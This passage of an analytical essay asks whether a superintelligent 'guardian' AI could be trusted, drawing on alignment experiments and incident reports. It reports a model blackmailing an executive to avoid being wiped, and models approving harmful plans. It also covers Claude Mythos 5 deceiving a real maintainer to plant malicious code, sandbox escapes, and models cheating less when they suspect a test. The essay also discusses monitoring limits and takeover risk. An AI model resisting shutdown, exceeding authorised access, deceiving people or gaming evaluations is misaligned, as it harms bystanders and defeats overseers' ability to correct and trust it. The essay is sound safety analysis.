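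It is also doubtful that the training produced much virtue. In one email scenario, the virtuous Qwen model learned that an executive was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair. It anonymously threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Its instructions for the scenario were to put business results above strict ethical constraints, but its constitution ruled out exploiting anyone's vulnerability. In another scenario, it approved the launch of a drug with an unresolved safety warning 48 per cent of the time. The virtuous version of Mistral-Large approved 63 per cent of all the harmful plans. A truly virtuous AI might behave quite differently from these models.

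Even so, a guardian that refuses wicked orders protects people from a bad owner but not from its own mistakes. A machine that refuses an order because it is sure the order is wrong can refuse to be switched off for the same reason. If it is mistaken and more powerful than everyone else, nobody can overrule it. Del Pinal and colleagues stress that they measured dispositions towards autonomy, and that a virtuous superintelligence might well decide to let people flourish, but they add that whether people did so "would not be entirely up to us". Such a guardian could be benevolent and still fail the fourth condition, that people could accept its power.

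### The obedience dilemma

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes an "AGI alignment dilemma", in which an AI that does what its owners want can serve a tyrant, but one that doesn't may overrule everyone. The paper defines an aligned AI narrowly, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Yudkowsky's original Friendly AI was different, because it would eventually have given its programmers' requests no special weight.

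Omohundro argues that almost any advanced AI would have a reason to acquire resources, and with them power. The argument that an unaligned AI would take over rests on this claim. An aligned AI removes this danger but gives its controllers more power than any existing technology could. They could take over a country covertly, or manipulate its people into accepting them as rulers. A would-be dictator needs an AI that obeys, so progress in alignment can make this kind of takeover more likely.

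Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the first half of the dilemma. The first is that extreme power may be no more useful to an AI than moderate power, especially if the AI can pursue its goal by more specialised means. They reply that many goals have no natural limit, and that a very capable AI could use the specialised means and seek power as well. The second objection is that an AI might have a set of habits instead of a single goal that it always maximises. They reply that such an AI could probably still plan, and that training might reward the habit of seeking power. They consider the argument credible but not established.

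The two dangers would also grow differently over time for a guardian. Suppose an obedient guardian passes to a new leader every five years, and each leader has a 2 per cent chance of ordering something catastrophic. Over a century, the chance that at least one of the 20 leaders does so is 33 per cent. If a guardian follows its own judgement instead, most of the risk comes at the start, when its builders settle its values. With these invented numbers, the independent guardian would be safer over the century if the chance of badly wrong values were below 33 per cent and the values did not change later.

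A third kind of guardian would refuse wicked orders but never resist being switched off or corrected. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment need not increase misuse in principle, but argue that many current techniques probably do. Anthropic is attempting something like this compromise. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it aims for "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" but also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development.

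The weakness of the compromise is that anyone allowed to correct the machine could also train it to stop refusing. A tyrant would have it retrained before giving the wicked order. People would therefore need laws and institutions to control who may retrain the guardian, and these would have to survive a machine that could help its owners overturn them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly conclude that good governance is essential, along with technical measures that keep an AI under control even if its goals are bad.

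The experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues suggests that the trade-off exists but can be reduced. The one-sentence virtuous model approved fewer harmful plans than the control and also resisted less, but no version did very well on both measures. The most obedient Qwen model still acted against 29 per cent of the decisions and approved nearly two-thirds of the harmful plans. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem by having no goals of its own, but its owners could still ignore its warnings.

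### The July 2026 attack on a real software project

The scenarios in these experiments were fictional, but in July 2026 a test by Britain's AI Security Institute led to an attack on real people. The institute had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

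In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and refused it. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the institute knew of no real-world harm but had never before seen unprompted deception of a real person this severe. Models from more than one company took unauthorised actions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions in 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

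One possible excuse is that the model thought everyone it met was part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this excuse for the institute by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 did often conclude that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The institute's blog post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

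Mythos 5 could evidently tell right from wrong in this case when someone asked, but it did not reliably act on that knowledge. This is a problem for any plan to judge a guardian's benevolence by questioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that invalid justifications make an AI harder to monitor, because someone reading its reasoning may mistake a bad excuse for an honest error.

The test resembles a guardian's job more closely than most tests do. To stop a hostile superintelligence, a guardian would probably have to break into computers, so its builders could not simply leave its safeguards against hacking switched on. Its enemy would also create fake people and evidence, so the guardian would often have good reason to doubt that someone was real. A guardian that resolved such doubts in whichever way suited its task would be dangerous to bystanders even if its overall aim was good.

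Anthropic had already found four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no other incidents as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare in testing and training, although only about 2 per cent of the records suggested that the model could have reached a real system. The evidence also depends on one Claude model reporting the misconduct of others.

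### Fewer violations and more suspicion

Anthropic's next models behaved much better in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on trials in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly analyses such assessments, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low.

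However, Mythos 5.2 is also better at noticing tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it does not suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they notice the test.

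A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and called the results very tentative.

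Anthropic measured how often the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its choices. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in a set of behavioural tests and, in 43 per cent of them, found evidence linking awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

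Without that information, the 3.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios. This is only an illustration, because the 96 per cent comes from a different evaluation. Let *u* be its rate of violations when it suspects nothing, and let suspicion multiply that rate by *f*. The measured rate is then

0.96*fu* + 0.04*u* = 3.1%.

| Effect of suspecting a test | *f* | Violations when it suspects nothing |
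|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.1% |
| As large as in peralice's experiment | 0.21 | 13% |
| Prevents every violation | 0 | 78% |

Under the middle assumption, Mythos 5.2's figure would still be well below the 39 per cent measured for Mythos 5, so most of the improvement would be real. Under the last assumption, Mythos 5.2 would be worse than Mythos 5. That assumption is extreme and nothing in the evidence points to it, but the sandbox result alone does not rule it out.

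Tests can still reveal serious faults. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The faults reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The case gives some reason for hope, because the tests worked and the company accepted a delay despite strong competition. It also shows that a newer model isn't always better behaved than an older one. A team racing to build the first guardian could get a similar result, and would then have to choose between a machine it didn't trust and a delay that might let a rival finish first.

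### What this implies for a superintelligent guardian

Today's models do not meet the first condition even at their present level of ability. A guardian would also need far lower failure rates than developers can demonstrate. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions that could each end in disaster, and people will accept a total risk of one in 1,000. The chance of failure in each decision must be at most about one in ten million. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need some 30 million trials without a failure, and the guardian would have to be unable to tell those trials from real decisions.

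Good monitoring would make this easier. If a monitor stopped 99 out of every 100 failures before they did harm, 300,000 clean trials would be enough. Developers already use one AI to check the actions and written reasoning of another. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Jordan Taylor's personal view is that oversight works fairly well at present, though perhaps only because today's models are easy to oversee. A superintelligent guardian would be much harder to oversee, because its monitors would be either less intelligent than the guardian or superintelligences that people would also have to trust.

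The hopeful reading is most likely to hold for later models if AI continues to improve gradually. Developers could then find each model's faults, correct them in the next one, and use trusted models to help examine their successors. The fall in sandbox violations suggests that training can reduce a known fault quickly. But this process works only if people survive the faults and can still retrain the model, and a guardian that already controlled the world might prevent both.

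A model that recognises a test and behaves well may behave equally well outside it, so awareness of tests is not evidence of bad intentions. Researchers may also learn to detect or suppress that awareness inside the model. But if they can't, more good test results will add little to their confidence at a time when they need much more of it.

Monitoring a model in real use can reveal behaviour that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review had cleared the model for wider internal work. The institute therefore wants developers to release models in stages and renew permission at each one. A guardian's builders could do this while the guardian was still weak enough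 to stop. At the final stage, however, it would become able to stop every rival, a situation that no earlier stage had tested, and it might by then be able to refuse to stop if its builders withdrew permission.
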